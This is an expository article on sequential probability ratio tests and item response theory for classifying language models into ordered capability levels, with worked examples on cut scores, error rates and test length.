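# Sequential classification of language models into several ordered capability levels

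## Ability scales, cut scores and the test for a single boundary

Sequential classification sorts test takers into ordered levels with few questions. The examiner gives one task, scores it, and then either names a level or gives another task. Wald (1945) laid the statistical foundation in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and the method was first used for quality control of manufactured goods. Eggen (2008) reports in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* that Ferguson applied it in 1969 to decide whether a student had mastered a subject, and that from 1983 onwards psychometricians combined it with computerised tests that draw on a bank of calibrated questions. Researchers have since begun to treat language models as the test takers.

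Suppose an evaluator has to place a new language model in one of three levels, according to the difficulty of the software faults it can find. Two points on a scale of task difficulty separate the low, middle and high levels. Some AI developers tie safeguards to tiers of roughly this kind. Every task, or item, takes computing time, and an expert needs perhaps an hour to mark the answer. The bank holds several hundred items, but if the model fails the first dozen easy ones, there is little point in running the rest. Schools face a similar problem. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) includes a test that places a grade-8 student below Basic, at Basic, or at Proficient or above in the 2019 science round of NAEP, the US national assessment.

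The evaluator needs to know which level a model belongs to, not exactly how good it is. Eggen distinguishes two aims of testing, precise estimation of ability and classification into one of a few proficiency classes, and they lead to different stopping points. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) explains that an adaptive test built for estimation often stops when the estimate is precise enough. A classification test stops once there is enough evidence to assign the model to a group. A rough estimate is enough to classify a model far from every cut score, but classifying a model close to one may take as long as estimating its ability, or longer.

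### A common scale for models and items

Both aims need a scale on which models and items sit side by side. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, supplies one. It treats ability as an unobserved number θ and links θ to the chance of success on each item. A common version for items scored right or wrong is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL):

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a_i(\theta-b_i))}$$

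Here $b_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, the ability at which success and failure are equally likely, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. If $a=2$ and $b=0$, a model at θ = 0 succeeds half the time, a model at θ = 0.5 about 73% of the time and a model at θ = 1 about 88%. Because θ and $b$ share a unit, one chart can show both. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes such a chart, the Wright map, which shows whether the difficulty of most questions is far below the test takers' ability (too easy) or far above it (too hard).

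The evaluator needs values for $a$ and $b$ before the test begins. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted the 2PL to the answers of a group of language models, then held $a$ and $b$ fixed and estimated only θ for a new model. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, the 2PL makes the strong assumption that a model with a higher θ has a higher chance of success on every item, so it cannot represent two models with opposite strengths.

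Some direct evidence suggests that the 2PL is a sensible choice among formulas of this family. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted it to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, where θ measured how safely a model responds rather than how capable it is. A simpler formula with equal discrimination for all items failed on all eight benchmarks, because fitted discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each. Formulas with extra parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips rarely improved the fit. However, these benchmarks scored generated text, so the result may not carry over to multiple-choice tests, where guessing matters more. The choice of formula also affects classification. Thompson cites a simulation by Reckase in which applying a one-parameter formula to data from a three-parameter one in effect lowered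 the cut by 1.5 units of θ.

Items differ in how much they reveal about θ, and Fisher information measures this. For the 2PL it is

$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,(1-P_i(\theta))$$

The product $P(1-P)$ peaks at one quarter when $P$ is one half, which occurs at θ = $b_i$. An item is therefore most informative about abilities near its own difficulty. If success is nearly certain at two neighbouring abilities, observing a success hardly helps distinguish them. An item with $a=2$ and $b=0$ has information 1.00 at θ = 0, 0.42 at θ = 1 and 0.07 at θ = 2. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak but also narrows it.

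Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. If each item contributes 1.00, estimating θ to within ±0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 96 items. Showing that θ lies above a cut half a unit away takes only about 16, because an interval of ±0.5 is enough to exclude the cut. If the cut is only 0.1 away, it takes about 384. The number of items needed to classify a model grows with the inverse square of the distance between θ and the nearest cut.

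### Cut scores and the two ways to be wrong

A cut score is a point on the θ scale that separates two adjacent levels, so M levels need M − 1 cuts. The statistics do not determine where the cuts lie, so the organisation has to run a separate standard-setting study to find them, as Thompson notes. In the running example, the lower cut is at θ = 0 and the upper cut is at θ = 2.

Over-classification places a model in a higher level than its true one, and under-classification places it in a lower one. Which error is worse depends on how the classification is used. If the higher level triggers safeguards, under-classification leaves a capable model without them, while over-classification adds unnecessary safeguards to a weaker model.

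No test of practical length can reliably classify models very near a cut. If the cut is at θ = 0, models at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 give practically the same answers. Testers therefore define a small indifference zone from θ₁ = cut − δ to θ₂ = cut + δ and accept either classification inside it. According to Eggen, the zone can express either the measurement error that makes a guarantee impossible there or the examiner's indifference to how borderline cases are classified. The second interpretation demands more of a safety evaluator, who must decide in advance how far above the cut a model can be before classifying it as "below" is a real mistake.

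### Wald's test, step by step

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) decides which side of the cut a model is on by comparing two hypotheses about its ability θ. The lower hypothesis is that θ = θ₁, the lower edge of the indifference zone, and the upper hypothesis is that θ = θ₂, the upper edge. Before testing, the evaluator sets the tolerable error rates α, the chance of placing a model at θ₁ above the cut, and β, the chance of placing a model at θ₂ below it.

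After each answer, the evaluator works out how much more probable that answer is under the upper hypothesis than under the lower one, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total. A success on item $i$ adds $\ln(P_i(\theta_2)/P_i(\theta_1))$, a positive number. A failure adds $\ln((1-P_i(\theta_2))/(1-P_i(\theta_1)))$, a negative one. Under the 2PL the total after $k$ items simplifies to

$$\Lambda_k = (\theta_2-\theta_1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i x_i \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{1+e^{a_i(\theta_2-b_i)}}{1+e^{a_i(\theta_1-b_i)}}$$

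where $x_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second sum depends only on which items the model took. As Eggen points out, the evaluator therefore only has to compare a weighted count of successes with known constants.

Any sequential test, in the definition that opens *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, allows three actions after each observation. In the SPRT for a cut score they are:

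- If the total is at or above $\ln((1-\beta)/\alpha)$, stop and place the model above the cut.
- If the total is at or below $\ln(\beta/(1-\alpha))$, stop and place the model below the cut.
- Otherwise, give another item.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. The following table shows the test for the lower cut at θ = 0, using invented answers and an indifference zone from −0.5 to 0.5.

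| Item | a | b | Answer | Chance of success at θ = −0.5 | Chance of success at θ = 0.5 | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | right | 0.269 | 0.731 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | wrong | 0.269 | 0.731 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | right | 0.047 | 0.269 | +1.74 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | right | 0.269 | 0.731 | +1.00 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | right | 0.378 | 0.622 | +0.50 | 3.24 |

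The fifth answer raises the total above 2.94, so the test classifies the model as above the cut. Item 3 is harder than the others, so a correct answer to it raises the total more, and a wrong answer would have lowered the total by only 0.26. Item 5 discriminates half as sharply as the rest and moves the total half as far as items 1, 2 and 4.

A zone this wide makes the test quick. Thompson illustrates a narrower zone, 0.3 on either side of the cut, with an item where the chance of success is 0.52 at the lower edge and 0.72 at the upper. With items like that, the same boundaries require ten successes in a row or six failures in a row to reach a decision.

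The two error rates can differ. An evaluator who is more worried about under-classification than over-classification could set β to 1% and leave α at 5%. The upper boundary barely moves, to 2.99, but the lower one drops to −4.55. If all items were like item 1, the test would still place the model above the cut once it had three more successes than failures, but would place it below only once it had five more failures than successes.

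The test stops at the upper boundary when the likelihood ratio, before taking logarithms, reaches $A$. Every sequence of answers that ends the test there is therefore at least $A$ times as probable under the upper hypothesis as under the lower one. Summing over all such sequences, a model at θ₂ is at least $A$ times as likely to finish at the upper boundary as a model at θ₁. These two probabilities are 1 − β and α, so $A$ can be at most (1 − β)/α, and Wald's method sets it to exactly that value. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped gives the lower boundary.

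The recipe is slightly inexact because the total usually jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it, as it did above with 3.24. Lehmann (2012), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, shows that this has little harmful effect on error rates. The true over-classification rate at the lower edge cannot exceed α/(1 − β), which is 5.3% when both targets are 5%, and the sum of the two true error rates cannot exceed the sum of their targets. In his example, which tests a success rate of 5% against one of 17%, targets of 5% and 10% gave true error rates of 3.1% and 9.9%. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, the inequalities behind the recipe still hold when the observations do not all follow the same distribution, which matters for item banks, but the standard formulas for average test length do not.

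### How long the test runs

If every item has $a=2$ and $b=0$, each answer in the example moves the total by exactly 1, and the test ends when successes lead failures by three or failures lead successes by three. The results then follow exactly from the theory of random walks:

| True θ | Chance of "above the cut" | Average test length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the cut) | 50% | 9.0 items |
| 0.25 (inside the zone) | 82% | 7.8 items |
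| 0.5 (upper edge) | 95% | 5.9 items |
| 1 | 99.8% | 3.9 items |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 3.1 items |

A fixed-length test would need eleven such items to keep both error rates at the edges under 5%. The sequential test saves nearly half of them at the edges and more further out.

That saving is typical. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that when either of the two hypotheses is true, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealised case in which evidence accumulates continuously. With equal error rates, the average saving over a fixed-length test lies between 36% and 75%. It is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%, and it reaches 70% only at error rates of two in ten million. With very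 unequal error rates, the saving can shrink to almost nothing, at least under whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm. These are mathematical results and don't show whether a given bank of items fits the 2PL.

The proof of optimality also covers only the two edges of the zone. The average test length typically peaks between them, where the SPRT can need more observations on average than a fixed-length test. In Lehmann's example, with success rates of 40% and 60% and error rates of 0.5%, the fixed test needs 160 observations, while the SPRT averages 170 when the true rate is 50%. A model right at a cut therefore needs the most observations, and its classification is still close to random. Eggen writes that a maximum test length is absolutely necessary in educational practice.

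Eggen simulated such a test with 5,000 examinees and an operational bank of 250 adult-education mathematics questions, using one cut and at most 25 items per examinee. At error rates of 5%, the average length fell from 23.2 to 15.4 to 11.4 items as δ grew from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations of ability. (Eggen's comment on these figures reverses the direction, but his later derivation agrees with them.) The share of correct decisions stayed between 95% and 96%. The 25-item limit probably explains part of that, because most tests with the narrowest zone must have reached or nearly reached it, which left the stricter rule little room to gain accuracy. Eggen also tried a rule based on estimation, which stopped once a confidence interval around θ no longer contained the cut. It took 15.4 items on average and got 94.6% of decisions right, about the same as the SPRT at the middle width. The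 SPRT needed clearly fewer items only with the widest zone.

### What a second cut changes

The five answers in the worked example put the model above the cut at θ = 0 but do not settle whether it is above the cut at θ = 2. With an indifference zone from 1.5 to 2.5, the same answers add up to −1.49, about halfway to the lower boundary. The one failure contributes −1.96, while the successes on items 1 and 4 add only 0.04 each, because a model on either side of the upper cut would almost certainly have solved them. The simplest remedy is to run a separate SPRT for each cut, but testing must then continue until both totals have crossed a boundary. Models in the middle level are the hardest to classify because the cuts are two units apart, so such a model is never more than one unit from the nearest cut, whereas a very weak or very strong model can be far from both.

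Adding a third level also raises the number of possible classification errors from two to six. Two of the six skip a level, by classifying a low model as high or a high model as low. A middle-level model can be under-classified at the lower cut or over-classified at the upper one. The test's designer must decide whether a two-level error should count for more than a one-level error, a choice that pass/fail tests don't require.

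With one cut, according to Thompson, the SPRT works best with items that carry the most information at the cut, whoever is taking the test. With cuts at 0 and 2, the evaluator could place two items halfway between, at $b=1$, or one item at each cut. The better choice depends on the items' discrimination, $a$. If $a=2$, the halfway pair gives information of 0.84 at each cut and the split pair gives 1.07. If $a=1$, the halfway pair gives 0.39 and the split pair 0.36. With either plan, the evaluator may waste items on a cut that earlier answers have already settled.

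On real benchmarks, the best items for a low cut can also differ from the best items for a high cut. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ranked the items of MGSM, a multilingual school arithmetic benchmark, by their information at θ = −1 and again at θ = +1, and kept the top half each time. Under the 2PL, the two selections had an average Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items in either selection) of 0.23. Two random halves would score about 0.33, so the items selected for the low cut were, if anything, less likely than randomly chosen items to be selected for the high cut. The size of this effect depends on the item bank and the formula. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test whose subject slices span a narrower range of difficulty, the one-parameter formula picked almost the same items at every θ, with similarities of at least 0.93.

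## One sequential test for each cut score

The oldest method for three levels runs one SPRT at each cut. Sobel and Wald published it in *A Sequential Decision Procedure for Choosing One of Three Hypotheses* (1949) for the mean of normally distributed measurements, and other statisticians later adapted it to success rates and to calibrated test items. In this paired-test rule, the evaluator runs a lower test at the lower cut and an upper test at the upper cut, and adds every answer to both totals. When one total crosses a boundary, that test keeps its verdict, "below" or "above", and later answers change only the other total. Testing ends once both tests have a verdict, and a table turns the two verdicts into a level:

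| Lower test | Upper test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| below | below | low |
| above | below | middle |
| above | above | high |
| below | above | cannot occur |

In the five-answer example with cuts at θ = 0 and θ = 2, the lower test ended "above" and the upper total was −1.49. Suppose the evaluator continues with items at the upper cut ($a=2$, $b=2$), each of which moves the upper total by 1. Two failures bring the total to −3.49, past the boundary at −2.94, and the model is placed in the middle level after seven items. To reach the high level, the model would need five more successes than failures on these items.

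The middle verdict is also useful outside grading, for comparing two success rates. A test with only two possible decisions must declare one rate higher even if they are equal. Van Eeden's *A Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions for Comparing Two Unknown Probabilities* therefore applies the paired-test rule to the difference between the rates, so that the middle level means "about the same". Armitage's alternative compares every pair of levels, so it needs three tests for three levels, where Sobel and Wald need two.

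### The rule as a weighted score

Under the 2PL both tests can share a single number, the weighted score $S=\sum a_i x_i$, which adds up the discriminations of the items the model has solved. Let the zone around cut $j$ run from $\theta_{j1}$ to $\theta_{j2}$, with width $w_j$. The reference score for that cut is

$$R_j=\frac{1}{w_j}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{1+e^{a_i(\theta_{j2}-b_i)}}{1+e^{a_i(\theta_{j1}-b_i)}}$$

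This is the weighted score the evaluator would expect from a model in the zone, averaged over all abilities in it. The SPRT boundaries lie at a fixed distance on either side:

$$L_j=R_j-\frac{B_j}{w_j},\qquad U_j=R_j+\frac{A_j}{w_j},\qquad B_j=\ln\frac{1-\alpha_j}{\beta_j},\quad A_j=\ln\frac{1-\beta_j}{\alpha_j}$$

Test $j$ ends "below" when $S\le L_j$ and "above" when $S\ge U_j$. With cut 1 as the lower and cut 2 as the upper, Eggen (1998), in *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, writes the rule for three levels in this form:

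- If $S\le L_1$, stop and choose the low level.
- If $U_1\le S\le L_2$, stop and choose the middle level.
- If $S\ge U_2$, stop and choose the high level.
- Otherwise, give another item.

After the five items of the example, $L_1$ is 0.82, $U_1$ is 6.71, $L_2$ is 5.54 and $U_2$ is 11.43. The model's score is 7 out of a possible 9. No score could yet place a model in the middle level, because $U_1$ is still above $L_2$, or in the high level, because the maximum score is below $U_2$. Only a model that had failed all five items would already be classified. After the two further failures, $U_1$ is 6.79 and $L_2$ is 7.54, so the model's unchanged score of 7 places it in the middle level. Eggen notes that it generally takes some items before $L_2$ exceeds $U_1$.

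Eggen's form differs slightly from the original because it uses only the current score. Under Sobel and Wald's rule, a model that has crossed $U_1$ stays classified as "above" even if its score later falls back below $U_1$, so testing can end sooner. The drawback is that the order of the answers matters. Simons points out in *A Sequential Three Hypothesis Test for Determining the Mean* that the final total and the number of observations do not fully determine the result.

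### Why the two verdicts cannot contradict each other

The chance of success on every item rises with ability, so the expected score is higher in the upper zone than in the lower one, and $R_1$ is always less than $R_2$. Since $L_1$ lies below $R_1$ and $U_2$ lies above $R_2$, no score after the same items can be both low enough for "below the lower cut" and high enough for "above the upper cut". The argument holds only if both tests use the same weighted score. According to Eggen, it works for the 2PL and any other model in the exponential family, the class of formulas in which one such score carries all the information about ability. A formula with a guessing parameter is outside that class and weights the answers differently at the two cuts, so the argument no longer rules out contradictory results.

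If the tests keep their verdicts, a contradiction could still arise at different times. A model might fail its first items, receive "below" from the lower test, then recover and receive "above" from the upper one. This cannot happen if $L_1\le L_2$ throughout, because the upper test has then already ended "below" by the time the lower test does. Likewise, $U_1\le U_2$ rules out a model that starts strongly, receives "above" from the upper test and then collapses. Van Eeden gives a pair of conditions for normal measurements that secure both inequalities. They carry over to the weighted score as

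$$\frac{B_2}{w_2}\le\frac{B_1}{w_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{A_1}{w_1}\le\frac{A_2}{w_2}$$

Zones of equal width on the θ scale, with the same error rates at both cuts, satisfy these conditions automatically. In other cases the conditions are stricter than necessary. The difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$ grows with every item while the boundary distances stay fixed, so a violation can do harm only early in a test. For items that are all equally hard, de Boer's *Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions for Testing an Unknown Probability* gives an easier condition to check. An unbroken run of successes must end the lower test no later than the upper one, and an unbroken run of failures must end the upper test no later than the lower one.

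For M levels the evaluator runs M − 1 tests. If the $L$ values and the $U$ values both rise from cut to cut, the verdicts are always a run of "above" followed by a run of "below". Three tests can therefore end in only four of the eight possible patterns, and the level is one plus the number of "above" verdicts. In terms of the score, level $m$ requires $U_{m-1}\le S\le L_m$, while the lowest level needs only $S\le L_1$ and the highest only $S\ge U_{M-1}$. Testing stops once the tests on either side of the chosen level have ended, because every test further away has ended by then. Paulson, in *A Sequential Decision Procedure for Choosing One of k Hypotheses*, later gave a different procedure for any number of intervals, which keeps the total chance of a wrong decision below a preset value.

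### An example with cuts at 50% and 80%

Suppose all items are equally hard, so that a model has the same chance of success on each. The cuts are success rates of 50% and 80%, each zone extends five percentage points on either side of its cut, and all error rates are 5%. Both tests then have boundaries at +2.94 and −2.94.

The lower test compares 45% with 55%. A success adds ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201 and a failure subtracts the same amount. Since 2.94/0.201 = 14.7, the test ends when the numbers of successes and failures differ by 15.

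The upper test compares 75% with 85%. A success adds ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.125, and a failure adds ln(0.15/0.25) = −0.511, so one failure cancels about four successes. Starting from zero, the test ends after 24 successes in a row or six failures in a row. The lower test ends after 15 successes or 15 failures in a row, so the two tests satisfy de Boer's condition. They still break one of van Eeden's conditions, because the zones are equal in percentage points but have widths of 0.40 and 0.64 on the θ scale.

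If a model's true success rate is 65%, its lead in the lower test grows by an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 per item, so it reaches 15 after about 15/0.30 = 50 items. In the upper test, the total changes by an average of 0.65 × 0.125 − 0.35 × 0.511 = −0.097 per item, so it reaches −2.94 after about 2.94/0.097 = 30 items.

For a model exactly at 50%, the lead in the lower test has no tendency to grow in either direction. It moves up or down by one at random, and such a walk takes on average 15² = 225 steps to get 15 away from its start. The same methods give the average lengths for other models:

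| True success rate | Lower test | Upper test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 items | 9 items |
| 50% | 225 items | 15 items |
| 65% | 50 items | 30 items |
| 80% | 25 items | 134 items |
| 95% | 17 items | 32 items |

The paired test lasts as long as the slower of its two tests. That is nearly always the lower test for the weak model and the upper test for the strong one. For the 65% model either test can finish last, so the average length is more than 50 items. De Boer's exact formula for the average adds the average lengths of the two tests and subtracts the average number of items until the first verdict. This puts the 65% model's average below about 80 items, and it is probably much closer to 50.

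The division also assumes that the totals land exactly on the boundaries. This holds for the lower test, where a lead of 15 is a whole number of steps, but in the upper test a single failure can make the total overshoot the boundary by up to half a unit. Simons measured the effect of overshoot in 10,000 simulated runs per case, with normal measurements, means of −1, 0 and 1 for the three levels, and a target of 98% correct. At the middle mean, Sobel and Wald's formulas put the average length between 7.6 and 12.0 observations, while the simulated average was 13.2. Halfway between two levels, the formulas gave 17.9 to 19.7 and the simulation gave 23.7. The extra observations raised accuracy slightly above the target, to 98.8% at each of the three means. Those tests were short, and overshoot should matter less in a test of 50 items or more.

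That random walk's length averages 225 items with a standard deviation of about 183, so some borderline models finish in 60 items and others take 500. All these figures assume that the answers are independent and the items are equally hard.

### How the errors add up

Each test has its own α, for a wrong "above", and its own β, for a wrong "below": α₁ and β₁ at the lower cut, α₂ and β₂ at the upper. De Boer works out what they imply for the combined result. Apart from the slight inexactness of Wald's boundaries, the limits are:

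| True ability | Verdict that makes the result wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the lower zone | Lower test ends "above" | at most α₁ |
| Inside the lower zone | Upper test ends "above" | below α₂ |
| Between the zones | Lower test ends "below", or upper test ends "above" | at most β₁ + α₂ |
| Inside the upper zone | Lower test ends "below" | below β₁ |
| At or above the upper zone | Upper test ends "below" | at most β₂ |

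The rule can misclassify a model in the lowest or highest level only through an error at the cut bordering that level. It can misclassify a middle-level model at either cut, by placing it too low or too high. These two errors cannot occur together, so the chance of misclassifying the model is exactly the sum of their probabilities. With all error rates set at 5%, that chance is at most 10%.

An evaluator who wants an error rate of at most 5% at every level can follow de Boer, who keeps α₁ and β₂ at the overall target and splits that target between β₁ and α₂. In the symmetric case, β₁ and α₂ are each 2.5%. The boundary for "below" in the lower test then moves from −2.94 to −3.64, and the boundary for "above" in the upper test moves from 2.94 to 3.64.

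That precaution is often unnecessary. A model's error chance reaches 10% only if the model is at both the top edge of the lower zone and the bottom edge of the upper zone, which requires the zones to touch. In the example with cuts at 50% and 80%, a model at 55% gets a wrong "below" from the lower test 4.7% of the time, but a wrong "above" from the upper test only a few times in a million. A model at 65% ends up in the wrong level less than once in 2,000 tests. The sum of the two error chances matters only when the cuts are so close together that a middle-level model is always near both.

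The evaluator sets only four error rates, none of them specifically for errors that skip a level. Simons found that these errors almost never occur in any reasonably accurate test of this type, and regards this as an advantage. In the example, if the items fit the assumed formula, a model with a true rate of 45% has less than one chance in ten million of being placed in the high level. Under that assumption, an evaluator who is most concerned about two-level errors needs no special provision against them.

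### A stricter error rate at a dangerous cut

Suppose that in the same example only the high level triggers safeguards. To miss fewer high-level models, the evaluator lowers β₂ from 5% to 1% and leaves the other three rates alone. As in the test with one cut, this moves the boundary for "below" to −4.55 and hardly changes the other. Wald's approximation for the average length of the upper test gives:

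| True success rate | β₂ = 5% | β₂ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30 items | 47 items |
| 75% (bottom edge of the upper zone) | 78 items | 123 items |
| 85% (top edge of the upper zone) | 89 items | 98 items |

The test lengthens most for models below the boundary, because it now takes more evidence to classify them as below it. For a model at 85%, the one the evaluator worries about, the test is only about 10% longer. The 65% model needs 17 more items in the upper test, but its lower test already takes 50 on average, so the paired test lengthens by less than 17. Test length grows logarithmically as the error rate falls, and each further tenfold reduction in β₂ adds about 65 items for a model at 75%.

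Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a change is worthwhile. In Eggen's simulation with one cut and a 25-item limit, halving both error rates from 10% to 5% raised the average length from 12.5 to 15.4 items at the middle zone width, but raised the share of correct decisions only from 94.9% to 95.2%. The error rates apply to examinees at the edges of the zone, and most simulated examinees were presumably further away, where either setting would have classified them correctly. A safety evaluator may care more about the few models near the edge than about the average.

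Unequal rates can also violate the conditions that prevent contradictory verdicts. With equal zones, van Eeden's conditions require that $B_2$ not exceed $B_1$, and a lower β₂ raises $B_2$ alone. In the example with cuts at θ = 0 and θ = 2, suppose a model fails two very easy items ($a=2$, $b=-3$) by a slip at the start. Both totals fall to about −4. That ends the lower test "below", but the upper test, whose boundary is now −4.55, continues, and a long run of successes on hard items could still end it "above". Setting β₁ to 1% as well removes the problem but lengthens the lower test. The evaluator can instead use the score form, which uses only the current score and so cannot produce both verdicts, but it would place this model in the low level after two items.

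### When the items run out

A bank of a few hundred items may not be enough for a model exactly at a cut. In the 50%/80% example with a limit of 100 items, the lower test would reach no decision about 73% of the time for a model at 50%, and the evaluator must then force one. *Computerized Classification Testing in More Than Two Categories Using Stochastic Curtailment* (Wouda and Eggen, 2009) does this by dropping the error-rate terms from the boundaries and comparing the score directly with the reference scores. A score below $R_1$ means low, between $R_1$ and $R_2$ means middle, and above $R_2$ means high.

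Eggen's 1998 report instead uses the midpoint between the two boundaries of each test. If α and β are equal, the midpoint coincides with the reference score and the two methods agree. If the evaluator has lowered β₂ to 1%, the methods differ because the midpoint of the upper test's boundaries is at a total of −0.78. If the items run out when a model's upper total is −0.5, the midpoint method puts the model in the high level and the other method puts it in the middle level. For an evaluator who lowered β₂ to avoid missing dangerous models, the midpoint seems the better choice, since it also makes forced decisions less likely to miss them.

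Limiting the number of observations can raise the error rate well above the intended maximum. De Boer calculated two examples designed for a maximum error of 5%. With zones of 20–40% and 60–80%, a limit of 25 observations raised the true maximum error to 15%. With zones of 15–45% and 55–85%, the same limit raised it only to 7%, because most of those tests would have ended by then anyway. Without a limit, the test with narrower zones could need more observations on average than the 55 required by an equally accurate fixed-length test, but only when the success rate was near the middle of a zone. With the limit, both tests needed fewer observations on average than equally accurate fixed-length tests at every success rate.

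## Tests that compare all levels at once

The paired-test rule tests each cut separately and then combines the results. Two other rules compare all the levels at once, using the whole set of answers, and stop when the evidence favors one level strongly enough. Armitage published one of these, the pairwise rule, in 1950, and Baum and Veeravalli published the other, the posterior-threshold rule, in 1994. Statisticians abbreviate both as MSPRT, so a result about "the MSPRT" may concern either.

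In their basic form, both rules need one representative ability for each level instead of a cut between levels. Suppose all items are equally hard, and typical low, middle and high models solve 20%, 50% and 80% of them. Each level is then a simple hypothesis, meaning it fixes the exact probability of every answer. A sequence with $r$ right and $w$ wrong answers has probability $0.2^r0.8^w$ for the low model, $0.5^{r+w}$ for the middle one and $0.8^r0.2^w$ for the high one.

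### Armitage's pairwise rule

Let $f_i(n)$ be the probability of the first $n$ answers if the model has the representative ability of level $i$. After each answer, the evaluator calculates the ratio of these probabilities for every pair of levels, which gives a matrix of likelihood ratios. Testing stops at the first $n$ where some level $i$ satisfies

$$\frac{f_i(n)}{f_j(n)}\ge K_{ij}\quad\text{for every other level } j,$$

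and the evaluator chooses that level. The thresholds $K_{ij}$ can differ from pair to pair. Novikov (2023), in *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model*, describes the rule as one SPRT for each pair of levels, all running until every test that involves one particular level favours it. With two levels it is Wald's test.

The error limits follow from Wald's argument for a single boundary. The chance of placing a model from level $j$ in level $i$ is at most $1/K_{ij}$. With $M$ levels, a model can be placed in any of $M - 1$ wrong ones, so setting every threshold $K_{ij}$ to $(M - 1)/\alpha$ keeps its total chance of misclassification at or below $\alpha$. For three levels and a 5% limit, the threshold is 40.

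Suppose a model gets its third item wrong and all the others right. The last three steps of the test are:

| Right | Wrong | High against middle | High against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 17.2 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 1 | 27.5 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1 | 44.0 | 262,144 |

The test stops after item 11 and places the model in the high level. Without the failure, it would have stopped after eight successes. The middle level takes longer to reach because it has a neighbouring level on each side, and an answer that counts against one neighbour counts in favour of the other. The test needs at least 18 answers to choose the middle level. Nine successes and nine failures are enough, as they put it ahead of both neighbours by a factor of 55.5.

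### The posterior-threshold rule

Baum and Veeravalli's rule starts from prior probabilities $\pi_i$, the evaluator's estimate of how common each level is among the models to be tested. After $n$ answers, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of level $i$:

$$q_i(n)=\frac{\pi_i f_i(n)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(n)}$$

Testing stops as soon as one of these probabilities reaches 1 − ε. The chosen level then has at most a probability ε of being wrong, whatever the answers were, so the error rate averaged over models drawn from the prior is at most ε.

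With equal priors, the three rows of the table correspond to posterior probabilities of 94.5%, 96.5% and 97.8% for the high level, so a limit of 95% ends the test after item 10. This limit only controls the average error rate, and the rate at a particular level could be higher than 5%. An evaluator who wants at most 5% at every level can require odds of 40 to 1 for one level against all the others combined, which is a posterior probability of 97.6%. With equal priors, the likelihood of a level with those odds is at least 40 times that of each other level, so Armitage's error limits also apply. The test then stops at item 11, as before. A middle-level model now needs at least 20 items instead of 18, because the low and high levels share the remaining probability.

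Unequal priors can increase the evidence needed to place a model in a rare level and weaken the error guarantee for models in that level. Suppose the evaluator expects 90% of models to be low, 9% middle and 1% high. After ten successes and one failure, the posterior probability of the high level is 83%, and the model needs five more successes to reach odds of 40 to 1. The limit on the chance of placing a model from level $j$ in level $i$ is $\pi_i/\pi_j$ divided by the required odds, so a high-level model could have up to a 22.5% chance of being placed in the middle level. The average error stays low only because high-level models are rare. If missing one would be a serious error, the evaluator should use equal priors or limit that error directly.

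*Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) traces one variant of this test to Chernoff (1959). That variant compares the leading level only with its strongest rival and uses no priors. Baum and Veeravalli added priors and summed over all rivals. Dragalin and colleagues later kept the priors but again compared the leading level only with its strongest rival. When observations are independent and follow the same distribution, the variants have nearly the same average test length at very low error rates.

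### What optimality means with more than two levels

Wald's test is exactly optimal for two simple hypotheses, but Novikov knows of no direct generalisation to three or more. The best general result is approximate, and Gary Lorden proved it in 1977 for the pairwise rule. *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work by Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), compares the pairwise rule with all tests whose error rates are at least as low. As the error rates shrink, the pairwise rule's average length exceeds the shortest possible by an amount that tends to zero under every hypothesis. This is a much stronger property than the ratio of the two lengths tending to one, which would still allow the number of extra items to grow.

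Lorden's theorem assumes simple hypotheses and independent observations that all follow the same distribution. A bank with items of varying difficulty doesn't satisfy the same-distribution assumption. Log-likelihood ratios must also have a finite second moment, which they do for right-or-wrong items unless a hypothesis puts the success rate at 0% or 100%. In its basic form, the theorem also requires the error rates to shrink at similar speeds.

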